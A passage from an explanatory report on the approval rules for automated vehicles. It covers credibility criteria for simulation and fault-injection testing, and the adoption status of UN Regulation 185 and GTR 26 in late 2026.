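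The rules therefore require test environments, including virtual ones, to meet credibility criteria. The EU has had similar criteria since 2022 in its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). They come down to five questions about a simulation:

- What can it represent, and what are the risks of relying on it?
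- How closely does it reproduce measured data?
- Are its data and algorithms sound?
- Do the people who use it have the necessary training and experience?
- Does it suit the conditions in which the vehicle will drive?

A manufacturer could answer all five with data from normal driving, but that would not be enough for fault injection. The drone's golden runs also agreed well, but that agreement did not show which faults the bench would miss. An authority that wants to rely on simulated faults should ask for a comparison with some of the same faults on the real vehicle, including a random sample of those that looked harmless. A proposal from June 2026, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would partly address this. It would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain, and to describe how the system responds to failures, for example with redundant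 parts or a fallback mode.

### Status in late 2026

UN Regulation 185, the version for members of the 1958 treaty, was not yet in force in November 2026. The notice from the United Nations (2026) is dated 30 July 2026, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the member states object within six months. That puts the date at the end of January 2027, later than the "roughly one month" that WAM reported in June. With 62 members, the number given in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, 13 would have to object to stop it. This seems unlikely, since more than half of the members voted in June, all in favour. Once the regulation applies, a vehicle approved in one of these countries can be sold in the others without further checks.

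Global Technical Regulation 26, the version for members of the 1998 treaty, does not bind manufacturers directly. The United States, Canada and China are among the countries that voted for it. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start the process of adopting some or all of the text into its own rules, and must give notice if it finds that it cannot. In the United States, NHTSA is also revising its voluntary guidance on automated driving and plans to take comments until the end of July 2027.

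A guidance document went to the forum's session in mid-November 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it covers how to assess driving in failure situations, how to approach test environments and how to structure a safety case. The experts have also begun a second phase of work, which includes further provisions on credibility and testing. Japan has asked whether systems that use a single network for the whole driving task need their own requirements, because it is hard to see how such a network reaches a decision or to reproduce what it did. Engineers who inject faults into such networks, including PilotNet, face the same difficulty. The United Kingdom has suggested considering new requirements for how a vehicle should behave when it expects remote support and gets none, as happened to Waymo's cars in San Francisco.
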